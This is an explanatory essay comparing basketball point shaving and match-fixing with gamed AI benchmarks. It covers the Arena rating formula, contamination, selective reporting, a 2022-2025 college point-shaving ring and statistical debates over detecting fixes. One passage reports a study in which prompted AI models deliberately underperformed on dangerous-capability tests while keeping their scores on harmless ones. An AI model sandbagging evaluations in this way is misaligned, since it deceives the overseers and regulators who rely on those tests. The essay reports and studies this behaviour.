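# Point shaving, spot-fixing and gamed AI benchmarks: what happens to a measure of performance when its results can be bought

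## How a result can be bought, in sport and on an AI benchmark

Match-fixing means arranging the result of all or part of a sporting contest in advance, usually so that somebody can win bets on it. Benchmark gaming is a looser term for the ways in which an AI model's developer, or anyone else with an interest in the model, can get it a test score that its ability does not justify. In both cases, money depends on a number that represents performance, so a person who can change the number can profit. But a bribed player usually does worse than they could, while a gamed benchmark usually makes a model look better than it is.

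### Selling the margin instead of the game

When a strong team meets a weak one, few people want to bet on the weak one to win. Bookmakers get around this with a point spread, the margin by which they expect the favorite to win. If Team A is a ten-point favorite over Team B in a basketball game, a bet on Team A pays only if Team A wins by more than ten, which is called "covering" the spread. A bet on Team B, the underdog, pays if Team B wins outright or loses by fewer than ten. If Team A wins 80–68, it has covered the spread. If it makes two fewer two-point baskets, it still wins, 76–68, but the bets on Team B pay instead.

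A player who misses those two baskets on purpose is point shaving, which means deliberately playing below their ability so that their team fails to cover, whether or not it loses the game. The University of Illinois' *No Foul* (2006) treats this as something that players on the favored team do, and they can take the bribe and still win. Later accounts use the term more broadly. In an example from the UNC School of Law's *Point-Shaving and Policy Failure* (2026), a player on the underdog shaves points to help the other side win by more than the bookmaker's ten-point spread. The broader usage seems right, because a team expected to lose by ten can lose by fifteen without much surprise.

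Bookmakers also take prop bets, which are bets on an event within a game rather than on who wins, such as how many strikeouts a baseball pitcher records. Spot-fixing means arranging one such event, such as a pitch in baseball or a delivery in cricket. Match-fixing strictly means arranging the result, though people also use the word for any kind of fixing.

A fixer recruits and pays players and arranges the bets. A lost match is the hardest of these things for a fixer to buy. The player has to give up the win and whatever comes with it, and in a team sport one bad performance may not be enough, so the fixer needs several players, each of whom is a possible witness. A shaved margin is easier to buy because a favored team can still win, which leaves its standing unchanged. A single bad pitch is easier still, because one person controls it completely and it looks like any other bad pitch.

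The growth of betting has cut the price further because bookmakers now take bets on parts of a match. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *United States of America v. Isaiah Adams* (2025), describes bookmakers offering separate spreads on the first half of a basketball game, so a player can take money to underperform in one half and play the other honestly. A bribed tennis player may need to lose only one set, according to Front Office Sports' *Does the U.S. Need to Worry About Match-Fixing?* An executive at the bookmaker PointsBet told the outlet that much of the fixing happens at the lower levels of sport, where $10,000 means a lot to a player who is barely covering costs.

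### Benchmarks and what a high score earns

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a rule for marking them, that researchers use to score AI models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) compares a benchmark's data to the lines on a professional basketball court. Every court has the same lines, so a win in Toronto is comparable to a win in New Orleans.

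The history of benchmarking shows why researchers wanted a shared test. Around 1960, Bledsoe and Browning reported that their method could recognize 78.4% of hand-printed characters. Highleyman and Kamentsky repeated the method on their own collection of characters and got 19.6%. In the 1980s the US defense research agency DARPA had a separate government institute test the systems it was funding, so that officials no longer had to rely on engineers' own accounts of progress. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by 10%. It kept some of the ratings secret from the teams as a held-out test, to stop them from tailoring their models to the answers. A team won in 2009, but even an honestly won score can be a poor guide to what a buyer is getting. Netflix never used the winning system, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering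 work.

Many people besides researchers now follow these scores. Companies use them to choose models, which is why *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls benchmarks an important lever for marketing. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues write in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) that rankings based on users' votes affect publicity, funding, developers' revenue and users' choices. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter writes in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* that leaderboard positions are "worth real money (especially from investors)", and that investors and the media want numbers that are simple to interpret.

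Governments now use benchmarks too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues expect benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models the European Union's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. That spending gives some idea of what a good score is worth to a developer, though there is nothing corrupt about it.

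### Question sets, votes and the Arena score

AI leaderboards come in two main kinds, and *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) notes that people can manipulate both. One kind uses a fixed set of questions. A program marks each response against a reference answer or with an automatic check, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, then runs tests on the code it writes. Anyone with the questions and the model can repeat the evaluation. But because the questions stay the same, they or their answers can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination.

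The other kind has no answer key and relies on votes. The best-known example is the leaderboard first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena and now Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both models before choosing a winner, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Votes cast once the names are visible do not count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The first ranking, published in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), covered nine models and about 4,700 votes. Two years later the total had passed 3 million, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

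To turn the votes into a ranking, the site gives each model a rating, its Arena score. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the chance that a voter prefers A's answer is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64. So, ignoring ties, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes. Equal ratings mean 50%, and a 400-point lead means about 91%.

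The formula also appears in chess's Elo system, which updates a player's rating after every game. Arena now uses the closely related Bradley-Terry model, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. It gives old and recent votes equal weight because it assumes that an AI model does not change. Arena then multiplies the results by 400 and adds 1,000 to produce chess-like numbers, a step it describes as cosmetic.

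The gaps near the top of the table are small. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's published ranking code, includes a top ten calculated from a sample of votes from 2025. Only 23 points separated second place from seventh. By the formula, the model in second would beat the model in seventh about 53% of the time, a difference few users would notice. If the developer of the seventh-place model could gain those 23 points by some trick, it would climb five places.

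### Four routes to a corrupted result

In sport, fixers usually pay the performer. In a case US prosecutors announced in January 2026, fixers allegedly offered college basketball players $10,000 to $30,000 a game to underperform, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *26 People Charged in Alleged Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*. A model can't be bribed, so in AI the money goes into preparation instead. *The Benchmark Trap* reports a suspicion that developers pick training examples that closely resemble the tasks in SWE-bench. The parallel with sport is weak here, because athletes also train for the events they enter and this isn't considered cheating.

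Influencing the scorer carries over to AI benchmarks much better. A referee with money on the underdog can call close fouls against the favorite. Arena ranks models by public vote, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) cites work by Min and colleagues showing that a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, could significantly change the top of the ranking.

Inside information can make a bet profitable without changing the game, whereas knowing the answers to a benchmark changes the score itself. In October 2025, US prosecutors alleged that a group had obtained private information from professional basketball players and coaches and passed it to bettors (Field Level Media, *U.S. prosecutors outline 8 NBA games in wire fraud, conspiracy indictment*, 2025). Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests.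 The model regularly solved easy problems added before September 5, 2021, but none added later, probably because it had memorized the older ones. Such contamination can be accidental, when a developer collects training text from the internet without checking it for test questions, so a suspicious score does not prove that anyone cheated.

The remaining method is to choose which results to report. An amateur golfer who hands in only the scorecards from bad rounds will get a more generous handicap. Teams in a league have little room to do this because the league records every game, but AI developers have much more. They can test several private variants (unreleased versions of a model whose scores stay unpublished) and then release the one that did best. The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 models centered on this practice. Some of the best variant's lead over the others will be luck. The rules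 in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still let developers test multiple variants and see the results privately, but the site marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

### Why the direction matters

A fixer who wants a worse performance needs little more than a player willing to miss shots on purpose. Inflating a benchmark score requires access to the questions, to the voters, or to many results to choose from, because nobody can get a hard question right just by deciding to. Developers often have that access already, and they profit directly from a higher score. They don't need an outside fixer or a bet, so there may be no suspicious wagers for an investigator to trace.

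Point shaving and inflated benchmark scores also harm different people. When a team shaves points, it performs below its ability, and the people who bet on it lose money. An inflated score overstates a model's ability and harms those who rely on the score when they buy or fund the model.

AI has one real counterpart to point shaving, which is deliberately underperforming on a test. Researchers call this sandbagging. A developer might want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid regulation. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Weij and colleagues used prompts to get leading models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their performance on tests of harmless ones.

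### Earlier comparisons with sport

The conclusion of Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* comes closest in print to comparing benchmark gaming with fixing. It recalls a one-day cricket match in 1981 in which New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie. The Australian bowler, Trevor Chappell, rolled the ball along the ground so that the batter could not hit it far enough. The rules allowed this until cricket's authorities banned it. Orr and Kang liken this to developers tuning a model to a benchmark without improving it in any way that matters. The analogy fits exploiting a rule but not fixing, because Chappell was trying to win and nobody had paid for the delivery.

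Other papers have borrowed from sport for narrower purposes. *FAIR* (2025) draws on chess and its statistical checks for suspiciously good moves to find ways to protect programming contests from human entrants who use AI. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) tests how easily a few altered results can change a ranking. It includes professional basketball and tennis results alongside Arena votes, but only as more data. Researchers who want a model for how people might rig Arena tend to look to elections. For example, Fleisig and colleagues trace the site's weaknesses to those of the Borda count, a voting method in which a candidate earns a point for each rival a voter ranks below them.

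No published work appears to compare gamed benchmarks with bribed players at length, so the comparison here is a new argument. Whether it holds depends on the individual cases.

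## The college basketball point-shaving ring of 2022 to 2025

On January 15, 2026, federal prosecutors in Philadelphia announced charges against 26 people over fixed basketball games in China and the United States. Most of the public detail comes from the 70-page *Indictment* (2026) in United States v. Smith, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Prosecutors say the scheme ran from September 2022 to February 2025 and that, in its college phase, more than 39 players on more than 17 teams fixed or tried to fix more than 29 games.

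Guilty pleas have since confirmed part of the indictment. Jalen Smith and Shane Hennen, two of the six alleged fixers, have admitted their roles, as have at least three players, Dyquavion Short, Cedquavious Hunter and Isaiah Adams. Their pleas leave no real doubt that the ring existed and bribed players. Prosecutors' claims about anyone who has not pleaded guilty remain allegations.

### From the Chinese league to US campuses

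Hennen and Marves Fairley were high-stakes gamblers who also sold betting advice. They started with China's top professional league, where they allegedly bribed Antonio Blakeney, a former Chicago Bulls player who was averaging more than 32 points a game for the Jiangsu Dragons. On March 6, 2023, Jiangsu was an 11.5-point underdog against Guangdong. The fixers bet at least $198,300 on Guangdong through one Philadelphia casino. Blakeney scored 11 points and Jiangsu lost by 31.

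Nine days later Blakeney wasn't playing, so a teammate allegedly agreed to take a bribe in his place. Jiangsu, a 15-point underdog this time, lost by 41, and the fixers set aside $20,000 for the teammate. In April Hennen texted an associate: "Nothing guaranteed in this world but death, taxes and Chinese basketball." Around then, Fairley allegedly left nearly $200,000 in cash in Blakeney's storage unit in Florida.

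US college basketball offered many more games to fix, with more than 350 schools in Division I, its top level. But the players had no reason to trust a pair of gamblers, so the group recruited people who already had connections in college basketball. Smith trained players in North Carolina for scouting events, Roderick Winkler had coached youth teams, and Alberto Laureano had played in college. David Metcalf, the US attorney in charge of the case, said these connections gave the scheme "gravitas and legitimacy", as Purdum reported for ESPN in *Many college players among dozens charged in point-shaving plot* (2026).

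The fixers typically began by messaging players on social media. They then held a group video call in which they named the game, the margin and the price, usually $10,000 to $30,000 a game. Smith sometimes sent players photographs of stacks of cash. After a successful fix, Smith or a courier brought the money to the campus or somewhere near the team's hotel.

Players who agreed often recruited others. One at Saint Louis University allegedly recommended a DePaul University player to Smith, sending the player's statistics and the message "Worst team in the big east". Smith answered that he already had that player. Three players allegedly kept fixing games after they transferred to new colleges. Some players refused. In November 2024, Smith offered to show a group at Kennesaw State $200,000 in cash and was told they weren't interested.

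### Why underdogs, first halves and poorly paid players

In all 29 college games that the indictment describes, the ring's fixers bet against an underdog. In classic point shaving, by contrast, a player on the favored team takes the money and can still win the game.

Prosecutors don't explain why the fixers chose underdogs, but the appeal is easy to see. Bookmakers expected the University of New Orleans to lose to Vanderbilt by about 33 points in December 2024. With Short and Hunter in on the fix, it lost by 44, and few people watching would have found that suspicious. A player who expects to lose anyway also gives up less by playing badly.

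This still depends on the favorite continuing to score. In March 2024, Coppin State was tied at halftime with South Carolina State, a nine-point favorite. Smith texted a Coppin State player that the game needed to be "a blowout". South Carolina State won by only three, and the bets lost. The player later apologized and said that the opponents were too bad to hold a lead.

In 16 of the 29 games, the fixers bet only on the first half. Tampa Free Press, in *'Death, Taxes, And Chinese Basketball'*, suggested that this cut the time players had to spend manipulating the score. It also let them play properly after the break. In December 2024, Eastern Michigan, the underdog, trailed Wright State by 11 points at halftime, enough for the fixers to win their bets. Eastern Michigan then came back to win 86–82, so the final score alone gave no sign of the fix.

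First-half fixes seem to have been more reliable, too. The fixers won their bets on 13 of those 16 games, compared with 7 of the 11 games where they bet mainly on the full game. In the remaining two games, they bet on both the first half and the full game, and won once. These are small numbers, and the choice of players may explain some of the difference.

The ring looked for players for whom a bribe would "meaningfully supplement or exceed" their income from endorsements and appearances, known as name, image and likeness (NIL) income. The law firm Troutman, in *From Locker Room to Sportsbook* (2026), concludes that smaller programs are especially exposed. It adds that frequent transfers give coaches less time to get to know their players.

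Players who were cheap to bribe still had to be good enough to affect the game. While arranging a fix with one player, Smith asked who else would take part and said he needed "that other leading scorer". The fixers also wanted several players per team, because an honest teammate who played well could spoil a fix. During the first half of DePaul's game against St. John's, Smith complained by text that an honest player was doing too well. A bribed teammate allegedly replied that they were keeping the ball away from him.

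The extra players seem to have been worth paying for. The ring won its bets on 10 of the 12 games for which the indictment identifies at least three players as taking part in the fix, and on 11 of the other 17. In two of the games where the ring lost its bets, the indictment doesn't make clear that any player had agreed to take part.

### The fixer's arithmetic

At standard odds, a bettor risks $110 to win $100. If p is the chance of winning, the bettor breaks even when 100p = 110(1 − p), which gives p = 110/210, or 52.4%. An honest bettor whose picks are no better than a coin flip will therefore lose money over time.

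For a stake of S dollars, the average profit is:

Average profit = p × S × (100/110) − (1 − p) × S

A $100,000 bet with an even chance of winning returns an average of $45,455 − $50,000, a loss of about $4,500. Suppose a fix raises the chance of winning to 80%, an illustrative figure that is close to the ring's record on first-half bets. The average profit becomes $72,727 − $20,000, or about $52,700. A $20,000 bribe reduces it to about $32,700. If the fixer pays the player only when the bet wins, as was usual in this ring, the bribe costs $16,000 on average and the fixer keeps about $36,700.

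The fixer pays the same bribe regardless of the size of the bet, so a fix is worth buying only if the fixer can bet a lot. With an 80% chance of winning, each dollar staked earns about 53 cents on average. The fixer must therefore stake roughly $38,000 just to cover a guaranteed $20,000 bribe, and bookmakers don't have to accept bets that big. A person placing bets for Fairley complained that one bookmaker had allowed only $12,000 on a game. In December 2024 Smith tried to bet $50,000 at a Kentucky casino, which refused the bet and let him stake $860. The ring got around such limits by spreading its money over many bookmakers and using "straw" bettors, people who placed bets on its behalf.

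A sportsbook can cap what a bettor wins from a fixed game, but there is no such limit on what an AI developer can earn from an inflated benchmark score. The developer can use the same high ranking to impress any number of customers and investors at no extra cost.

ESPN's *Inside six college basketball games the feds say were fixed* (2026) adds up the college bets in the indictment to at least $3.6 million. The fixers won on 21 of the 29 games, or 72%, but they bet about $1.9 million on those games and about $1.65 million on games where they lost all or most of their bets. Weighted by money, their success rate was only about 54%, barely above break-even. At standard odds, they would have made roughly $80,000 before paying bribes, and the bribes with a stated amount come to about $256,000.

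The ring probably did better than this. The indictment gives only minimum stakes, and it gives no exact figure for six of the winning games. The fixers also placed parlays, which combine several bets into one that pays more but wins only if every bet wins. A court later ordered Smith to pay about $1.1 million in restitution, which also suggests larger winnings. Even so, the figures show how much a fixed game still depends on luck.

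When Buffalo played at Kent State, the ring bet at least $424,000 on Kent State, which was favored by 8.5 points in the first half. Adams and two other Buffalo players scored a combined one point in the last 13 minutes of the half. The score was tied at 27 with less than five minutes left, and Kent State scored the next eight points, one short of the nine it needed to cover the spread. ESPN lists this bet as a winner, but according to the indictment most of it lost by half a point. One more Kent State basket would have improved the ring's overall result by roughly $800,000.

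Metcalf called the scheme "very successful" all the same, while conceding that one player's influence on a game is "not a guarantee".

### How the scheme came to light

Neither the indictment nor the accompanying press release from the U.S. Department of Justice identifies the betting alert, tip or informant that started the investigation. In the press release, the FBI's deputy director says the bureau's Philadelphia office had spent two years on the case. That puts the start around January 2024, shortly before the first college game in the indictment, which was played on February 17. If the dates are roughly right, the investigation may have begun with the Chinese games or with another case.

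Hennen and Fairley are also defendants in the New York prosecution over inside information from professional basketball, and the Philadelphia prosecutors thanked their New York colleagues for valuable assistance. These facts make a link between the two investigations plausible but don't establish which one led to the other.

The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs college sport, had opened betting investigations into about 40 players at 20 schools over the previous year, according to its president, Charlie Baker. He said the investigations covered almost all the teams in the indictment. The NCAA monitors betting on more than 22,000 contests, but Baker did not say in his statement whether its own alerts or the FBI prompted the investigations.

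The fixers left plenty of evidence in their text messages, in which they discussed games, bets and cash deliveries even as they warned one another to stop. In March 2024 Smith told a player that they had to "clean up how we text". In December he gave another player much the same warning.

Earlier rings were exposed because somebody talked. In January 1951 Junius Kellogg of Manhattan College reported that a former teammate had offered him $1,000 to shave points. The investigation that followed reached seven colleges and more than 30 players, some of them from the City College of New York team that had won both national tournaments the year before. In the 1978–79 season, gamblers paid Rick Kuhn, a Boston College player whom one of them knew from school, and Kuhn brought in a teammate. The New York mobster Henry Hill helped finance and organize the betting. In the first game they tried to fix,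 Boston College won by 19 points and the gamblers lost their money. The scheme stayed hidden until 1980, when Hill, facing drug charges, began cooperating with investigators. As in the recent case, the fixers reached players through acquaintances and couldn't always get the result they had paid for.

### The law and the sentences so far

The Sports Bribery Act of 1964 makes it a federal crime to influence a sporting contest by bribery, or to attempt or conspire to do so, as part of a scheme that involves interstate or foreign commerce. A player can therefore be guilty even if the bet loses. The maximum sentence is five years.

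Wire fraud carries up to 20 years per count, so it gives prosecutors much more leverage than bribery does. They argue that the fixers deceived the sportsbooks by betting as though the games were honest. The sportsbooks would not have paid out had they known, and ordinary bettors on the other side also lost money. The U.S. Department of Justice's table of defendants and charges, *Men's Basketball Point-Shaving Scheme*, lists 15 of the 20 college players as charged with both bribery and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and the other five with bribery alone.

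The bribery law covers only sporting contests, so it would not apply to someone who paid to distort an AI benchmark. A prosecutor would probably have to use general fraud law and show that the person had deceived a buyer or investor to get money.

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026. *Jalen Smith Pleads Guilty to Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, describes him as a leader who recruited, managed and paid players. On October 13 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay restitution (Rybaltowski, *Fixer in college hoops scandal receives six years in prison*, 2026). The sentence was the first in the case and two months above the bottom of the federal guidelines range, according to *NCAA Point-Shaving Fixer Jalen Smith Sentenced to Six Years* (Tupikova, 2026). Smith had also admitted illegally possessing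 a gun, which agents found when they searched his home in May 2025, so part of the sentence may be for that offense.

Hennen pleaded guilty the next day to bribery, conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud. He also admitted charges in the New York case over inside information. Field Level Media's *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes* (2026) puts the combined maximum sentence at 125 years, though actual sentences are usually far shorter. He is due to be sentenced in Philadelphia on February 25, 2027.

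The players have fared much better. On November 17 a judge sentenced Short to one day in prison, two years of supervised release and 100 hours of community service, and ordered him to pay $15,000. WHP 580's *Ex-College Hoops Player Sentenced For Point Shaving* (2026) notes that he cooperated early and that a prosecutor called him one of the "least culpable defendants". Bettors made about $33,741 from the three games he helped fix. At standard odds, that implies stakes of only about $12,000 a game, too little to justify even a $10,000 bribe in the 80% example. The NCAA has banned Short and Hunter for life.

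Adams, one of the Buffalo players, got six months in prison and must forfeit $17,500, according to The Jacksonville Focal's *Jacksonville basketball star Isaiah Adams sentenced in sports gambling case* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted 18 to 24 months, as Tupikova reported in *Isaiah Adams Sentenced in Buffalo NCAA Point-Shaving Case* (2026).

Players have received similar leniency before. A former University of Toledo player who took at least $3,000 from a gambler between 2004 and 2006 faced up to 30 months in prison. The judge gave him probation on the prosecutors' recommendation, according to AP's *Probation ordered in University of Toledo point-shaving case*. It makes sense to punish the organizers most harshly, but a player considering a $20,000 offer may notice how light the players' sentences have been.

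Hunter is due to be sentenced on January 19, 2027, and Rybaltowski expects several major sports betting cases to come to court that year. Unlike a guilty plea, a trial would let defense lawyers test the evidence by questioning the cooperating witnesses and arguing that a player simply played badly.

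## Can point shaving be found in the scores alone? The Wolfers study and its critics

Investigators usually learn of point shaving from informants. In *Point Shaving* (2006), the economist Justin Wolfers tried to find it in college basketball using only final scores and point spreads. He estimated that about 6% of strong favorites had shaved points, which would mean roughly 500 fixed games in 16 seasons. Other researchers have since confirmed the pattern behind that estimate, but most of them think honest play causes it.

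Economists call this kind of work forensic economics, and it has exposed misconduct before. Leonhardt, a New York Times columnist who wrote about the study in March 2006, pointed to earlier research suggesting that mutual fund traders were backdating trades. That research held up despite attacks from Wall Street, and New York's attorney general used it to force reforms.

### The symmetry test

Wolfers reasoned that fixers may prefer to bribe players on strong favorites (teams favored by 12 points or more), because those players can take a bribe and still win. If fixers do this, some games that a strong favorite would have won by slightly more than the spread will end up as wins by slightly less.

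To know whether there are too many of these narrow misses, one needs to know how many honest play would produce. Wolfers first checked that spreads were accurate on average, and they were: the winning margin rose by about one point for every extra point of spread. He then assumed that the errors were symmetric, so that a favorite beats the spread by a given amount as often as it falls short by that amount. If S is the spread and M is the favorite's winning margin, then without shaving:

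P(0 < M < S) = P(S < M < 2S)

Games in which the favorite wins but doesn't cover are on the left, and games in which it covers but wins by less than twice the spread are on the right. So a 12-point favorite should win by 1 to 11 points about as often as by 13 to 23.

The data came from 44,120 Division I games played between 1989 and 2005. Favorites as a whole covered the spread 50.01% of the time, according to Sports Illustrated's *Shaving Lather* (2006), but strong favorites covered only 48.37% of the time. The symmetry test showed a bigger discrepancy. *Is Point Shaving In College Basketball Widespread?* (Berkowitz, Depken and Gandar, 2016) reports that strong favorites won without covering in 46.2% of their games and landed in the matching range above the spread in 40.7%.

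### From a gap of 5.5 points to 500 games

At those rates, in 1,000 games with a strong favorite, the favorite wins without covering in 462 and lands in the upper range in 407. The other 131 are losses, huge wins and games that end exactly on the spread. The two ranges total 869 games, so under symmetry each should have about 435. On this reasoning, shaving moved 27 or 28 games from the upper range to the lower one, which Wolfers put at approximately 3% of strong favorites.

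A bribe doesn't always change whether a team covers. About half of the bribed teams would have failed to cover anyway, so for every game that a bribe changed, there should be another in which it made no difference. Doubling 3% gives 6%, or 60 games in 1,000. Without rounding it would be 55, the original gap between 462 and 407, because the 3% came from halving that gap.

If 500 suspect games are 6% of the games with a strong favorite, there were about 8,300 such games, or 19% of the sample. The suspect games are therefore about 11 in every 1,000 games overall, or roughly 1%. This estimate is a minimum because it assumes no shaving in the other 81%.

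Luck can't explain a gap this large in so many games. Berkowitz and colleagues also found almost exactly the same gap, 44.79% against 39.31%, in games played between 2007 and 2013.

### The innocent explanations Wolfers rejected

In NPR's interview *Economist Claims to Have Evidence of Point Shaving* (2006), the host offered Wolfers two other explanations. Bookmakers might set spreads too high for famous teams, or big favorites might let up. Wolfers replied that either habit should lower a favorite's results across the board, with fewer huge wins as well as fewer narrow covers, and that letting up might also cost a team some games. But the shortfall was concentrated around the spread, and strong favorites won as often as expected. Since the spread is a number set in Las Vegas, he saw no reason for honest players to respond to it.

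When the host brought up an NCAA survey in which 1.5% of players said they knew of a teammate who had taken money to play badly, Wolfers replied that this was close to his own estimate. The survey only weakly supports his estimate, because several players can report the same teammate and the survey didn't count games.

NPR asked Wolfers whether he could name a suspicious team. He said he had tried, but no single team had played enough games, so his method could suggest that point shaving was happening but not which teams were involved.

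His conclusion therefore depended on three assumptions, all of which critics have disputed: that fixers choose strong favorites, that margins in honest games are symmetric, and that bribery is the only plausible cause of any asymmetry.

### Professional leagues as a comparison

Borghesi (2008), in *Widespread Corruption in Sports Gambling*, looked for the same pattern in professional leagues, where players earn so much that they have little reason to take a bribe. The study compared 43,656 college basketball games with 28,905 from the National Basketball Association (NBA) and 6,015 from the National Football League. The pattern appeared in the professional leagues too, so something other than point shaving was probably responsible.

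This is a good objection to the third step, though its premise about pay is less secure than it used to be. Prosecutors have accused Malik Beasley, who spent nine years in the NBA, of manipulating his play to help gamblers, according to Law360's *NBA Vet Beasley Among Latest Indicted In Gambling Dragnet*. But a few corrupt professionals wouldn't be enough to support Wolfers's conclusion, because bribery could explain the professional pattern only if it had been common for decades. Schmidt and Stuck offer him better support. They found symmetric margins in eleven seasons of college football, so the asymmetry isn't present in every sport.

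Borghesi attributed the gap to sportsbooks inflating the spread because many people like to bet on favorites, but this effect looks too weak to explain it. In the sample that Berkowitz and colleagues used, strong favorites beat the spread by an average of 0.01 points, so the spreads were almost exactly right on average. Subtracting half a point from every spread shrank the gap to 2.28 percentage points, but it also made the spreads too low on average.

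### Basketball games cannot end in a tie

Johnson (2009), in *NCAA "Point Shaving" as an Artifact of the Regression Effect*, raised two objections to the symmetry assumption. First, Wolfers identified strong favorites using the betting market's own estimate. Some teams have a high estimate because bettors have overrated them, and these teams tend to fall short of it. Second, a basketball game tied at the end of normal time goes to overtime. A strong favorite usually wins in overtime, but by only a few points, so it wins without covering the spread.

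Overtime accounts for only part of the gap. Berkowitz and colleagues found that 100 of 4,561 games with a strong favorite went to overtime. The favorite won 69 of those 100 games but never covered the spread. Leaving out overtime games reduced the gap by about a quarter, from 5.48 points to 4.06.

Their figures also show that strong favorites lost 5.7% of their games and won about 7.9% by at least twice the spread. If margins were symmetric around the spread, these shares would be about equal. Shaving cannot explain the difference, because a bribed player who takes care to win doesn't prevent losses or create huge victories. The difference accounts for about 22 of the 55 games per 1,000 in the gap.

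Berkowitz and colleagues tried to avoid the symmetry assumption by using the odds on which team would win. If half of strong favorites cover, the share that wins without covering should equal the chance of winning minus 50%. Corrected for a known bias, the odds implied a 93.19% chance of winning, so 432 favorites in 1,000 should have won without covering. The actual number was 448, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

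This cuts Wolfers's discrepancy by about 40%, not by the more than two-thirds they report. Their figure compares 5.48 points with 1.60, but the two numbers measure different things. A gap of 55 games between the ranges means that only about 27 games moved, because each one leaves the upper range and joins the lower, so the fair comparison is 27 games against 16. Doubling the 16, as Wolfers doubled his own figure, would still leave about 3% of strong favorites under suspicion, so the test weakens his estimate but doesn't refute it.

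### How teams play with a big lead

The most damaging objection was that coaches change tactics late in a game to win, without aiming for a particular margin. A team that is ahead runs down the clock by holding the ball longer before shooting, which gives both teams fewer chances to score. The trailing team shoots quickly, tries more three-pointers and fouls on purpose to get the ball back.

Borghesi and Dare's *A test of the widespread-point-shaving theory* (2009) reached this explanation by looking at each team's score separately. Bookmakers set a line for the two teams' combined points as well as for the margin, and the two lines together give an expected score for each team. If the expected total is 140 and the spread is 14, the favorite should score 77 and the underdog 63. A team shaving points should score less than expected or let its opponent score more. Stevin Smith, who fixed games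 while playing for Arizona State in the 1990s, mostly eased off on defense because bad shooting would have been easier to notice.

Strong favorites showed neither sign of shaving. They scored about as many points as expected and allowed slightly fewer. Borghesi and Dare concluded that these teams might be the least likely to shave, which challenges Wolfers's first step. Their conclusion goes a little far, since a few fixed games might not show up in an average over thousands. Borghesi and Dare also found hints that underdogs were underperforming, a result that attracted less attention at the time.

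Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, instead looked for games in which shaving was implausible. If a fixer bets heavily on the underdog, the spread should shrink before the game. In one of two tests described in the University of Illinois' *Researchers dispute study pointing to college basketball point shaving*, they therefore compared 4,350 games in which the spread had grown with 4,956 in which it had shrunk or stayed the same, and found similar patterns in both groups. They recognized that this test wouldn't catch a fixer who bet small amounts or spread the bets around.

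For the second test, they used games between lesser Division I teams for which Las Vegas offered no spread. They estimated an expected margin from Sagarin ratings, a published measure of team strength, and adjusted it for home advantage. Favorites still won by slightly less than the expected margin more often than by slightly more. This is hard to reconcile with bribery, because there was little or no betting market in which a fixer could profit. It also answers Wolfers's point about Las Vegas, since these games had no Las Vegas spread.

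Bernhardt also suggested another possible reason besides late tactics, which is that strong teams have better substitutes. If its best players get into foul trouble, a strong team may still win narrowly, while a weak team in the same position can collapse.

Gregory (2018), in *Do basketball scoring patterns reflect illegal point shaving or optimal in-game adjustments?*, tested whether late tactics alone could produce a gap of the right size. The study models a game as a series of decisions about shots. The team with the ball has 35 seconds, and at each chance to shoot it either takes the shot or waits for a better one. Early in a game it should aim for as many points as possible, but near the end the best choice also depends on the score and the time left.

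Gregory used first halves from 5,258 games to estimate how good each side's chances were, then simulated second halves in which both teams played only to win. Stalling hurt the leader less than hurrying hurt the team behind, so leaders changed their play more, and leads tended to shrink or grow more slowly. When Gregory applied Wolfers's test to these simulated games, it indicated shaving in roughly 7% of those with spreads above 16 points, even though no simulated player had shaved points.

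The details also fit the model. When the simulated teams ignored the clock and always tried to score as many points as possible, the gap almost disappeared. In real games, leads at halftime were nearly symmetric, so the asymmetry must arise in the second half. Real teams also stalled and hurried as the model predicts. In the last five minutes, a ten-point change in the score changed the average possession by more than two seconds.

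Diemer and Leeds (2022), in *The Point Spread as a Reference Point*, object that bettors would notice predictable coaching and the spread would fall to allow for it. But because the spread is a single number, lowering it can correct the average error or balance the number of covers and misses, but can't change the shape of the distribution of winning margins, which Wolfers tested.

After Gregory's result, the symmetry assumption is very hard to defend. The general problem can be put in terms of odds:

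Odds of fixing after seeing a pattern = odds before × P(pattern if games are fixed) / P(pattern if games are honest)

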